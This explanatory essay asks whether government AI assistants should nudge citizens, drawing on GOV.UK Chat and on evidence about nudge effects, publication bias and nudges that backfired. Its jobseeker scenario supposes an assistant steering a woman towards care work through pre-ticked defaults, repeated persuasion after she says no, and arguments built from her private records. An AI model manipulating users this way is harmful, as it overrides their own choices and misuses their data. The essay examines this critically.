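# Should government AI assistants be allowed to nudge citizens?

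## What is a nudge, and how could a government's AI assistant deliver one?

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without removing any option or materially changing what the options cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In their best-known illustration, a school cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level and more pupils take it, although cake is still available at the same price. Thaler and Sunstein use the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which a person chooses. It includes which options appear and in what order, how they are worded, and how much effort each one takes. It also includes the default, which is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. British employers, for example, must enrol most of their staff in a workplace pension,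 so those workers save for retirement unless they opt out.

Governments have tested nudges for more than fifteen years, mostly in letters, forms and text messages. Some now also run state assistants, which are conversational AI systems that a public body offers to citizens. People ask them about tax, benefits, driving and work. Unlike a letter, which arrives once and usually has the same words for everybody, an assistant writes a new reply for each person and can respond to objections. Governments can therefore use assistants to nudge people, and also to influence them in ways that go well beyond nudging.

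Suppose a government wants more unemployed people to take training courses. It can inform them by publishing the list of courses and the entry rules, or persuade them by giving reasons why a course would be worth their time. It can also pay them to enrol, or compel them by cutting the benefits of anyone who refuses. A nudge changes only the presentation and leaves the courses, the reasons and the money as they were. For example, the government could shorten the enrolment form or send a text message the day before enrolment closes.

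It is not always clear what counts as a nudge. A text message about a deadline informs people who did not know the date, but it nudges those who knew it and would have missed it, because it works on them by arriving at the right moment. How free people are to refuse a suggestion also depends on who makes it. Claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, agree to a list of commitments with an official known as a work coach, and they can lose money if they break them. Because the department has that power, they may feel they have to follow even its friendly suggestions.

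### Nudge units and how they measure

In 2010 the British government set up the first nudge unit, a team that designs and tests nudges for government. The unit, called the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), was a small group in the Cabinet Office, and much of its early work was rewriting official letters. For instance, it added a line to late taxpayers' reminders to tell them that most people pay on time. In 2014 BIT left government and became a company owned by the Cabinet Office, the staff and the innovation charity Nesta. Nesta bought out the others in 2021.

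In the United States, the White House formed a Social and Behavioral Sciences Team in 2014, and a year later BIT opened a North American office that ran trials with city governments. The White House team ended with the change of president in 2017, but a companion office at the General Services Administration, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, kept running trials with federal agencies. BIT has also left the British government and now belongs to a charity. The government assistants come from a different part of government, the digital teams that run its websites and apps.

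Nudge units left behind a habit of measuring effects and a vocabulary for describing them. Suppose an employment office randomly picks 500 of its 1,000 jobseekers to get a reminder about a course. This is a randomised trial. Only chance separates the two groups at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the reminder is the cause. Suppose 85 of the 500 people without a reminder enrol, and 95 of the 500 with one. Take-up, the share of people who do what the intervention encourages, is then 17% without the reminder and 19% with it, a difference of 2 percentage points (pp). A press office could accurately call this a 12% rise, which sounds larger, so it helps to look for the percentage-point figure. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a 2 pp gap, so trials of small effects need many thousands of people.

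When an outcome is a quantity, such as hours spent looking for work, researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average). If jobseekers who get reminders search for an average of 11 hours a week, those who don't average 10, and the standard deviation is 5 hours, d is 0.2, which by convention counts as small.

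Publication bias occurs when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. If twenty offices try the reminder and only the three luckiest publish their results, journal readers will think reminders work much better than they do.

### What governments have deployed

The best-documented state assistant is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot inside the British government's phone app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, built it and runs it on Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic.

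*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes a design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of trusted text and a language model writes an answer from the results. Before anyone asks a question, GDS filters the pages of GOV.UK and splits them into pieces at their headings. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's official record of the version on trial in October 2025, the store held about 100,000 pages in roughly 700,000 pieces. A second, smaller model converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the software can find the right passage even when the question is worded differently.

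The language model first sorts each message by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer. For a question that the guidance can answer, the system finds the passages closest to it in meaning, then re-ranks them using weights that GDS staff have given to different kinds of document. The model writes its answer from these passages and links to the pages it used. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and any unintended advice before the user sees it.

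GDS tested this on the public before the launch. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 10,136 users in a web pilot and 641 in a later four-week pilot inside the app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The test is fairly strict, since assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK sets for its published pages, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS also reported that 73% of surveyed app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but these two figures deserve less weight because GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app study.

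Chat is a small service for now, but its potential audience is very large. GDS switched it on for app users on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, as GDS reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, put the app's registered users at 563,000 that month, so a little over 1% of them had tried Chat before any publicity. To use it, people sign in with a government account and then opt in. By July the app had passed 600,000 downloads, but GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026) gives only "thousands" for Chat itself.

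Chat's limits matter for nudging. GDS states that Chat "does not attempt to provide advice". It should therefore redirect a request for advice such as "which training course should I take?", but it will try to answer a factual question such as "Which courses are free for people on Universal Credit?" DSIT adds in its official record that Chat neither makes decisions nor helps to make them, and that it rejects any question containing a phone number, an email address or a card number. Chat has no access to the user's tax or benefit records. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS describes three screens that new users see. One explains what the tool is for, another covers the chance of mistakes, and the third explains what happens to conversation data and asks for consent.

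A separate British project drops the ban on advice. In August 2025 the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* invited AI companies to help build an agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent would be optional and focus first on employment, and a national rollout could follow from late 2027. The government picked Anthropic, which then announced an assistant that would give jobseekers personalised career advice, help them get into training and route them to the right service. It would remember earlier conversations so that people need not start from scratch each time. Users would control what it remembers and could opt out at any time.

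Civil servants in the government's AI Studio have built a careers prototype along similar lines. As Rodger explained in *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys*, an agent chats with the user to find out their goals and constraints. The system then combines the answers with careers data, some of it from the National Careers Service, to suggest careers and a step-by-step plan. The team tried it on people aged 16 to 24. One of them said it "feels completely personalised to me", which is encouraging, but this is one person's impression and doesn't show whether the plan led to a job.

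By late November 2026, the UK government's roadmap for digital services described the project's first pilot, with 16 to 24 year olds, in the past tense, but did not name Anthropic or give results. The roadmap also includes plans to make GOV.UK Chat more conversational by March 2027. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, is building its own jobs and careers service with personalised coaching, and the government had scheduled its launch in England for October 2026.

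Other countries are at a similar stage. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported that America.gov opened on 29 September 2026, with Google as technology partner. It answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. At launch it only gave information, but forms, applications and renewals are due from 2027. Singapore began public testing of a government chatbot in August 2026, and its officials told CNA that it does not replace helplines or staff (*Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). Ukraine has gone further. GDS named Ukraine's Diia.AI as the inspiration for its own plans to let people complete simple transactions inside a chat.

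This move from answers to transactions means an assistant could nudge people through defaults, such as boxes ticked in advance. When it fills in a form on a person's behalf, somebody has to decide what goes in each box if the person has expressed no preference.

Most of the general-purpose services do not have the stated aim of changing behaviour. When Chat launched, the UK government promised in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* to save people time, take pressure off helplines and help people find money they are entitled to. This does involve some behaviour change, since the government would like callers to type instead of phone and pensioners who never claim their benefits to claim them. But it does this by removing sludge, the friction that keeps people from something they want or are entitled to, and few people would object to that.

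The employment tools differ because their success depends on what people do. In November 2026, the Cabinet Office published *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026), which announced a twelve-month project, due to start in January 2027, for AI tools "guiding" 16 to 24 year olds into jobs, apprenticeships and training. Human advisers will still decide what support each person gets. The announcement does not describe nudging as the method, but a team that has to show more young people in work will eventually notice that the order in which options are listed affects which ones young people choose.

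### A jobseeker asks about training

A jobseeker might ask a government AI assistant what training she could do. Three free courses near her would suit her: bookkeeping, care work and lorry driving. The department behind the assistant would be happy with any of them, but it would prefer her to choose care work because local care homes are short of staff. The assistant could influence her in five ways.

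1. **Reminder.** It tells her, a few days ahead, that applications for the care course close on Friday.
2. **Ordering or default.** It lists the care course first, or opens an application form with that course already selected.
3. **Framing.** It mentions that most local people who retrained last year went into care (a social norm), or warns that she will lose her free place if she waits (a loss).
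4. **Argued persuasion.** She says care work does not appeal to her. The assistant asks why, answers her worry about the pay, and comes back to the subject two messages later with another reason.
5. **Personalised persuasion.** The assistant knows from her records that she has a child at primary school and left her last job over its night shifts. It builds its case around a care home with school-hours shifts.

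Reminders, ordering, defaults and framing are nudges in the ordinary sense, and nudge units have used all of them in letters and forms. Any social norm the assistant cites has to be true. If it tells her that most local people went into care when they did not, it is lying to her. Argued persuasion uses reasons and appeals over several turns of conversation to try to change a person's view or action, which a letter cannot do because it cannot respond to objections. It falls outside the definition of a nudge because it works through her reasons, although the phrasing in a long exchange can contain many small nudges. Personalised persuasion is argued persuasion adapted to data about her.

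GOV.UK Chat could do little of this now. It can't argue for a course of action because it is banned from giving advice, and it doesn't have her records to base a personal argument on. But the employment projects are developing some of the missing capabilities. The plan Anthropic announced includes memory across conversations, and the prototype Rodger described includes a chat that draws out a person's goals and constraints. In the UK government's *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), DWP wrote that it was exploring how to tailor its support using data the government already holds, on matters such as childcare needs, "always with transparency and consent". The same service will let DWP see how claimants are keeping the commitments they made to their work coach. Nobody has announced a plan to combine these capabilities to argue a jobseeker into a particular course, but a service that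 had them all could do so with a few changed lines of instructions.

Even if the designers ask for a neutral answer, the assistant has to name one of the three courses first. Alphabetical order always puts bookkeeping at the top. Random order shares the advantage of coming first evenly among the courses over thousands of jobseekers, but each jobseeker still sees one course at the top. Wording has the same problem. "Seven in ten people finish this course" and "three in ten drop out" report the same fact but leave different impressions. The assistant could give both, but it would have to put one first, and leaving the figure out is also a choice.

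In a real system, much of this happens before the model starts writing. The re-ranking weights in GOV.UK Chat help determine which passages the model receives. GDS chose them for a good reason, to put current and relevant guidance at the top, but different weights would produce different answers.

Agents that plan a series of tasks have even more ordering to do. Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* describes a test in which an agent had a map of government services and instructions to choose among them based on the goals it inferred for the user. Someone who has moved house and asks to update their driving licence gets that task first and others afterwards. Someone who has moved and is unsure what to do might get the change of address first, then a list that includes council tax and the electoral register. The agent might tell someone who asks about council housing that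 they would be better off applying for housing benefit. These responses all sound helpful, and in each case the system has decided what the person will look at first.

The designers are open about shaping behaviour. Kowalczyk wrote in *Actions, skills and modes* that with an agent that makes its own decisions, "design becomes a constraint system", in which designers shape behaviour through what they let the agent use and how they tell it to act. *Actions, skills and modes* suggests a set of "modes". A person planning for a first child might get an exploratory mode that avoids early commitment, and a person planning for retirement might get a careful mode with extra checks and more friction. Designing these modes is choice architecture because it involves deciding which choices should be slow and which should be quick.

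However, necessity can morally excuse, at most, the influence that the assistant cannot avoid. The assistant has to list the courses in some order and describe them in some words. It does not have to tick a box in advance, since a form can open with nothing selected. Nor does it have to mention what the neighbours did, bring up care work again after she has said no, or look up why she left her last job.

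The unavoidable nudge that comes from listing one option first is also hard to see from outside. GDS judges Chat on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and how closely an answer follows the text of GOV.UK. An answer that lists care work first and one that lists bookkeeping first could both get full marks on all six. Any effect on people's choices would show up only if somebody counted which courses they went on to choose.

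## How much do nudges change behaviour when governments test them?

When governments test nudges on the public, take-up rises by about 1.4 percentage points on average. The figure comes from *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of the University of California, Berkeley. They obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, the Office of Evaluation Sciences and BIT's North American office. This is the best evidence on the question because the records include trials that failed, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in a paper.

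The two units ran 165 trials between 2015 and July 2019. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 that assigned people at random, had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone enrolled. They also left out the one trial that changed a default, because it was so unlike the rest. That left 241 nudges and more than 23 million people. Most of the nudges were changes to letters, emails and postcards. In one trial, some members of the armed forces got the usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan, while others got a shorter, personalised one that set out the steps and stressed what they stood to lose.

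In the control groups, 17.3% of people did what the government wanted. The nudges raised this by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8.0%. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is 0.3 percentage points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But most of the nudges had a smaller effect than the average. The median nudge added 0.5 pp, and a quarter added less than 0.1 pp. DellaVigna and Linos fitted a statistical model to the results, which put about 78% of the trials in a group with an average effect of 0.35 pp and the rest in a group with an average of about 5 pp. Reminders to pay a sewer bill and emails about automatic payment were among the big successes, while a redesigned web page for recruiting people to a city board reduced applications.

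The results for work and education are weaker still. The units ran 24 trials in this area, testing 45 nudges, and the average gain was 0.49 percentage points. If 17% of jobseekers would enrol on a course without a nudge, the average nudge would raise the share to about 17.5%.

Effects are much larger in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos applied the same filters to two existing reviews of nudge research, which left 26 published trials with 74 nudges and about 505,000 people. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points, six times the gain in the government trials. This was a 33.4% increase over the control rate of 26.0%.

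### Why journals report bigger effects

Most of the gap comes from which results get published. Researchers usually call a result significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. DellaVigna and Linos compared the strongest result in each published trial with that threshold. Nine trials were just above it, with ratios between 1.96 and 2.96, and only two were just below, between 0.96 and 1.96. Human behaviour would not produce such a drop at exactly the point where a result becomes publishable, and the nudge units' trials show no drop there. The model implies that a study with no significant result is only a tenth as likely to be published as a study with one, either because journals reject it or because the researchers never write it up.

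A made-up example shows how much selective publication can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a nudge raises enrolment by 1.4 percentage points (pp), and many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 3 pp, roughly what a trial gives with 300 people in each group and 17% of the control group enrolling. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 pp, to count as significantly positive. Because the true effect is far smaller, only about 7% of teams will get such an estimate, and they will get it by chance. Their estimates will average about 7.2 pp. If journals publish only those, a reader who averages the published results will think the nudge is about five times as effective as it is, even though every team did its work honestly.

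If insignificant trials are published at a tenth of the rate of significant ones, as the model estimates, the published average drops to about 3.6 pp, which is still more than double the true effect. Larger trials reduce the distortion much more. The median nudge in the government trials reached 10,006 people, against 484 in the academic ones. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.5 pp and three-quarters of the trials are significant. Those trials average 1.6 pp, so selective publication would inflate the average only slightly.

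DellaVigna and Linos used their own data to simulate the government trials with samples as small as those in the academic trials. When they assumed that every result was published, the average effect stayed at 1.4 pp, because small samples make each estimate noisier but the errors cancel out across the full set of results. When they also applied the publication filter, the average rose to 3.35 pp.

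Correcting for selective publication lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 3.9 pp. On this basis, selective publication, made worse by samples too small to detect modest effects reliably, explains about 70% of the gap between academic and government results. The type of nudge explains most of the rest. Academic researchers approached people in person for 28% of their nudges, while the nudge units almost never did, and academics were also more likely to redesign the choice itself. Academic involvement made no difference, since government trials with academic partners averaged 1.0 pp.

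The 70% figure is rough. The model's estimates range from 66% to 77%, with wide margins of error. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded in an earlier version of the paper that publication bias and low statistical power could explain the whole gap.

The inflated literature has also affected what researchers expect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average effect in the nudge units' trials, the median academic said 4.0 pp and the median practitioner said 1.95 pp, which was much closer to the actual 1.4 pp. Someone who expects 4 pp will plan a trial that is too small to detect 1.4 pp, so the literature stays inflated.

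Some of the academic results were also wrong. *Meaningless Means #2*, a 2022 post by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson on their research-methods blog Data Colada, re-examined the studies with the largest effects. The three largest effects all came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket, in which a person dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that the organic bananas cost no more than other brands appeared to triple their share of sales, from 25% to 76%. However, the control group was the previous week's sales, so the comparison was not randomised. Another large effect came from a school-lunch study in which the nudged pupils also had a professional chef cooking for them.

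In their *Response to "Meaningless Means #2"*, DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the largest half of the academic effects, found one more study they would have preferred to exclude, and recalculated the average as 6.4 percentage points. This narrows the gap but doesn't change the 1.4-point figure, which comes from the other set of trials.

### Is the 1.4 pp itself reliable?

Even when no trial is missing, researchers can still report selectively within a trial by choosing which outcome to put first or which background variables to adjust for. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, looked for signs of this in the same 241 nudges. They fitted several models and weighted each by how well it matched the data. Models with selective reporting got 75% of the total weight. The pattern suggested that the missing results were mainly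 backfires, where a nudge moves behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

They also compared 32 plans published by the Office of Evaluation Sciences with the final reports. In 30 cases the report gave the main outcome as planned or openly explained the change, which is a good record. But 28 of the plans did not state a sample size, and 14 of the 22 reports that should have included extra checks did not. The researchers could not get BIT's plans. They call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right because the 75% to 25% preference is modest and depends on which models are compared. The true average could be a little below 1.4 percentage points.

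The measured effect of a nudge also depends on how a trial defines success. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, analysed 123 nudge trials and two large trials of messages about COVID-19 vaccination, and found smaller effects when researchers defined the outcome broadly. For example, if a text message contains a link for booking a course, counting bookings through the link overstates the message's effect, because some of those people would have booked by phone anyway. Counting everyone who starts any course gives a smaller, more accurate figure. They also found that nudges had less effect on people with little initial motivation than on people who were already fairly keen. A training reminder will therefore probably do most for a jobseeker who was already thinking of applying.

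The 1.4 pp average may also understate what nudging could achieve. DellaVigna and Linos point out that it leaves out defaults and includes every version tested in a trial, whereas a government would go on to use only the best one. But the version that does best in a trial has usually benefited from chance, so its lead tends to shrink when everybody gets it. The later government trials also had smaller effects than those from 2015 and 2016, averaging 0.97 pp against 1.88 pp.

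### The dispute over the average nudge

Meanwhile, psychologists were having a more heated argument about a different estimate. In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mertens and colleagues pooled the published research on nudging and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, which they called "small to medium". Replication Index counted 447 effects from 212 publications in their analysis.

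An effect of d = 0.43 is very large for this kind of intervention. Because d measures an effect in standard deviations, and a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation, d can be converted into percentage points. If 17.3% of people enrol, the standard deviation is about 38 percentage points, so an effect of 0.43 would add about 16 points and nearly double enrolment. The government trials do not normally find effects close to that size.

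Three letters in the same journal objected. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the effects and found that in most areas they stopped abruptly at or just below zero, with a long tail of very large positive effects. Estimates for weak or ineffective interventions should fall on both sides of zero, so the sharp cutoff suggests that failures went unpublished. Nearly two-thirds of the effects were also smaller than the meta-analytic average.

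Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three corrections to the data:

- A selection model estimates how much less often insignificant results get published, then gives more weight to the ones that did. If they appear a tenth as often, each one has to stand in for ten. The average fell to −0.01.
- A second method uses only the studies that were large enough to detect a realistic effect, which gave 0.07.
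- The last, called trim and fill, assumes that estimates should spread evenly around the true average and adds imaginary studies where one side looks empty. It gave 0.08.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combines many corrections for this bias. Some are selection models like the one above. Others fit a line relating the studies' effects to their precision, then use it to estimate the effect in a study with no sampling error. Averaging all the models, with more weight on those that predict the data best, gives an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

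That letter's evidence on whether nudges have an average effect was inconclusive, though its title led many people to believe that nudges had been debunked. The method also produces a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" almost equally well. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* later said that with hindsight the authors would have called the letter "No Overall Evidence".

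The corrected number is also much closer to the government trials than the titles suggest. A gain of 1.4 pp divided by a standard deviation of 38 pp is a d of about 0.04. The match is partly a coincidence, since the studies are different and the corrected average has a wide margin of error. Still, a government letter can be useful even when its effect is a d close to zero.

Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) rejects pooling these studies at all. It examines the studies behind the smallest and largest effects in two categories, reminders and food. The smallest reminder effect came from a Danish canteen that labelled a vegetarian meal "dish of the day". With the label, 4 of 37 students chose the meal, compared with 7 of 47 without it. The largest came from a study that sent bedtime text messages to teenagers. The messages had no effect on the group as a whole, but the pooled data included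 only the 20 white teenagers, for whom the effect was large. The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers who were served bigger portions of pasta ate more. The scientist who ran that study told Data Colada that it had nothing to do with nudging.

Simonsohn and colleagues argued that an average across different nudges doesn't tell anyone what to expect from a particular reminder. They also distrusted the corrected averages. Maier and colleagues had found an effect of zero for nudges about money, with no variation between studies. Taken literally, this would mean that automatically giving drivers a particular type of car insurance has no more effect than reminding people they promised to repay a loan, which Simonsohn and colleagues found hard to believe.

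Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* that nobody should design a study this way, and said they had used the pool of studies as they found it. But they defended averages as a check on surprising results. If a trial with 20 people finds a huge effect, a sensible reader will assume that much of it is luck and adjust the estimate towards the usual effect of similar interventions. For the bedtime messages, this adjustment reduced d from 1.18 to 0.07. They also calculated that only 21.5% of the effects in academic studies exceed 0.3 after correction.

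Data Colada is right that someone who knows the details of a planned nudge should look at trials of similar ones. But the average is more useful to a minister who is asked to fund a programme of nudges before anybody has designed them. The government trials are a better source for that average than the academic ones. In their *Response*, DellaVigna and Linos note that almost all the government trials change how a government communicates with citizens, so they are at least similar to one another.

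### What the 2026 reanalyses add

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied a newer version of the combined method to 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to get people to save energy and water, drive less, recycle or eat less meat, without paying them. The average improvement was a d of 0.09 before correction and zero after it. This time the Bayes factor was 63.5 in favour of no average effect, which is strong evidence.

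The analysis gave almost all of the weight to a single model, which draws a line through the results and treats larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias. But smaller studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as researchers visiting people at home instead of writing to them. Without models of this type, using selection models alone, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive.

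Most of these interventions were information campaigns, comparisons with other people and similar efforts. Only 11 of the estimates came from interventions labelled as nudges in the data set. Their corrected average was higher, at 0.17, but the range ran from 0 to 0.45, and 11 estimates are too few to support a firm conclusion. Information campaigns did worst, with strong evidence of no average effect.

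In September 2026, Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* re-examined the Mertens data and defended the nudges. Its main point is that the corrections assume the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of the effects must be negative. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models imply that many negative results are missing. But the same data would also appear if most nudges did roughly nothing, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired, and the published results alone cannot show which is true.

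The government trials come from a complete record, so they can help show which description fits better. Most of their results are close to zero, with some large gains and few large losses, which looks much more like the second description. DellaVigna and Linos also found that assuming a bell curve gave a poor fit and a biased average, so they allowed for two groups of nudges. The objection to the bell curve is therefore a good one, although the government records may contain too few backfires, which would slightly weaken the support for it.

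The blog post's own estimate is less useful for policy because its method uses only positive results, and a department choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will produce one. It puts the average effect among those results at a d of 0.37 after correction, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. The estimate does show that many published successes were probably real, and the post predicts that about 72% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

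### Which nudges hold up best

DellaVigna and Linos sorted the government nudges by the technique they used.

| Technique | Nudges (trials) | Average gain in take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the choice, e.g. asking people to make an active decision | 15 (12) | 7.0 pp |
| Reminders and prompts to make a plan | 76 (49) | 2.5 pp |
| Personal motivation, e.g. using a name or stressing a loss | 138 (76) | 1.8 pp |
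| Framing and formatting | 77 (47) | 1.4 pp |
| Simplification and information | 141 (73) | 1.2 pp |
| Social cues, e.g. what other people do | 88 (58) | 0.9 pp |

The typical government nudge combined about two of these techniques, so a good result for reminders may be partly due to another technique in the same letter. When the researchers adjusted for this and for differences in subject and setting, only redesigning the choice clearly stood out, with an extra 6 percentage points. More trials could easily change the ranking of the others.

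Defaults are the nudges most likely to have large effects. Szaszi and colleagues saw no reason to expect much from nudges in general but named defaults as an exception, and Simonsohn and colleagues pointed to large effects on organ donation and on doctors' prescriptions of generic drugs. Unlike a reminder, a default works even on people who never read the message. But the evidence comes almost entirely from outside the nudge units, which tested defaults in only one trial, and much of it comes from the same journals that published inflated estimates for other nudges. Defaults can also have small effects. In one study that Simonsohn and colleagues reviewed, 39% of economists paid to offset the carbon from a conference flight when they had to opt in, and 44% did when they had to opt out.

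A default also covers only the step that happens automatically. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos did not count a pre-booked flu jab as a default, because someone who does nothing will have an appointment but no vaccination. Similarly, if an assistant books a jobseeker onto the care course unless she objects, bookings will rise a lot, but she still has to turn up.

Reminders have the best record among the nudges that governments use routinely, presumably because some people intend to act but forget. Simplification has a smaller average effect, but the nudge units used it more often than any other technique. A clear letter also saves time for everyone who reads it, whatever they decide, and take-up figures don't measure that benefit.

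However, Maier and colleagues found corrected averages of about zero both for nudges that provide information and for the group that includes reminders. They analysed academic studies, and because their method couldn't rule out an overall average of 0.14, it would struggle to detect an effect of 0.04. The government trials are large enough to detect an effect that small, so they deserve more weight here.

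The medium also seems to matter. In the government trials, physical letters had an average effect of 2.4 percentage points, emails 1.1 and postcards 0.8. The average for websites was almost exactly zero, but only seven nudges used them. Governments do not choose the medium at random, so some of the difference will reflect what they were asking people to do. Only two of the 241 nudges reached people in person, and we would need separate evidence to tell whether a chatbot does better than a letter.

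### When a small effect is worth having

Suppose an employment department writes to 100,000 jobseekers about training, at a cost of £1 per letter. If the letter raises enrolment by 1.4 percentage points, 1,400 more people enrol, at about £71 each. If it raises enrolment by 0.49 percentage points, the typical effect for work and education, 490 more people enrol, at about £204 each. Either price could be good value if the course helps people find work. If the department only changes the wording of a letter it already planned to send, the extra cost is a few days of staff time, and even a tenth of a percentage point would pay for it. DellaVigna and Linos found the same average effect for nudges that used email or an existing letter as for the full set.

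A cheap nudge can still be a poor substitute for a stronger policy. If the government needs 10,000 more care workers, sending jobseekers a better letter will not recruit that many, though raising pay might. Hardaker and colleagues similarly think that financial incentives are more promising than nudges alone in climate policy.

The calculation also assumes that enrolling is good for the people who do it, but the trials provide little evidence about that. On average, the nudge units measured outcomes about 60 days after the nudge, which is long enough to count sign-ups but usually too soon to know whether signing up got people a job.

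## When have government nudges failed or done harm?

Some government nudges have had the opposite of their intended effect, and some have had no detectable effect. Others raised the number officials were tracking but caused harm elsewhere, sometimes years later. The evidence comes from road signs, web pages, videos, emails and default settings, not chatbots, so any conclusion about government AI assistants is an inference.

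### Messages that backfired

The best-known nudge to backfire was a road-safety message in Texas. In August 2012, the state's transport department began using its electronic highway signs to show how many people had died on Texas roads so far that year, hoping to make drivers more careful. *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2020) found that the message caused crashes.

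In most states this would be hard to measure, because the signs show death counts when there is nothing more urgent to display, which tends to be when the roads are safest. But Texas showed the count only in the week before the department's monthly board meeting. Hall and Madsen could therefore compare the same stretch of road at the same hour on the same weekday, for example from 2 to 3 pm on Thursday 18 July 2013 and on the other three Thursdays that month. As checks, they looked at the equivalent weeks before the campaign began and at the stretches of road leading up to a sign, where drivers had not yet seen it, and found no meaningful rise in crashes in either case.

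The study appeared in *Science* in 2022, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Electronic Signs Displaying Number of Traffic Fatalities Actually Cause More Crashes?* quotes the main results. Across 880 signs, crashes over the next 10 km rose by 1.35% in campaign weeks. The signs often showed something else even in those weeks, so the researchers also estimated the effect of displaying the fatality count, which was a 4.5% increase. They roughly estimated that the campaign caused 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas. By the time the study appeared, 28 states had used similar messages.

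Hall and Madsen think the message distracted drivers. It did more harm when the displayed death toll was higher, and the harm peaked in January, just before the count reset. Most of the extra crashes happened on busy, complicated stretches of road. They involved several vehicles, which suggests that drivers drifted out of their lanes rather than off the road. When the toll was low or the road was simple, the message may have helped. Crashes across the whole state rose by about 2% in campaign weeks, more than they did near the signs. This fits the distraction explanation less well, because a distraction that fades with distance should have a smaller effect statewide, but chance could account for the difference.

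Studies in Michigan and Virginia found less harm, but no measurable improvement in road safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022) summarises research in Michigan, where safety messages had no significant effect on crash rates. Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, found that Virginia's safety slogans were no more dangerous than its ordinary messages, but that signs switching between several screens of text increased crashes by 1.5%. These results do not contradict the Texas study, because slogans such as "Buckle Up For Safety" are much milder than a death toll, but they leave some doubt about whether the content or the format causes the harm.

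A British trial shows that a small design change can turn a gain into a loss. In June and July 2013, the Behavioural Insights Team and the Government Digital Service worked with health and transport bodies to test ways of asking drivers to join the organ donor register. People who had just renewed their road tax or registered for a driving licence on GOV.UK saw one of eight pages, which the website assigned in turn. The trial included 1,085,322 people, about 136,000 per page.

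The plain request produced 3,085 organ donor sign-ups. The best message, which asked people whether they would accept a transplant and asked those who would to help others, produced 4,256. A sentence about the thousands of visitors to the page who registered every day raised the odds of signing up by 25%. But when the designers put a photograph of a smiling group beside the same sentence, sign-ups fell to 2,879, fewer than the plain request produced.

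That is a drop from about 2.27% to 2.12%, or 0.15 percentage points. The trial tested seven messages, so a gap that small between one of them and the plain request could just about be luck. But the gap between the sentence with the photograph and the same sentence without it is far too large to be luck. The researchers guess that the photograph made the page look like advertising, so people closed it. A communications team might well have added such a picture without testing it.

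A state assistant could plausibly avoid some backfires by choosing when to nudge. For example, it could wait until a jobseeker has finished reporting her earnings for Universal Credit before reminding her about the care course. But bad wording would probably be harder to catch than it was in 2013. The photograph's effect came to light because 136,000 people saw the same page. An assistant might use an off-putting phrase in a few hundred private chats, worded slightly differently each time, with no comparison group.

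### Trials that found no effect

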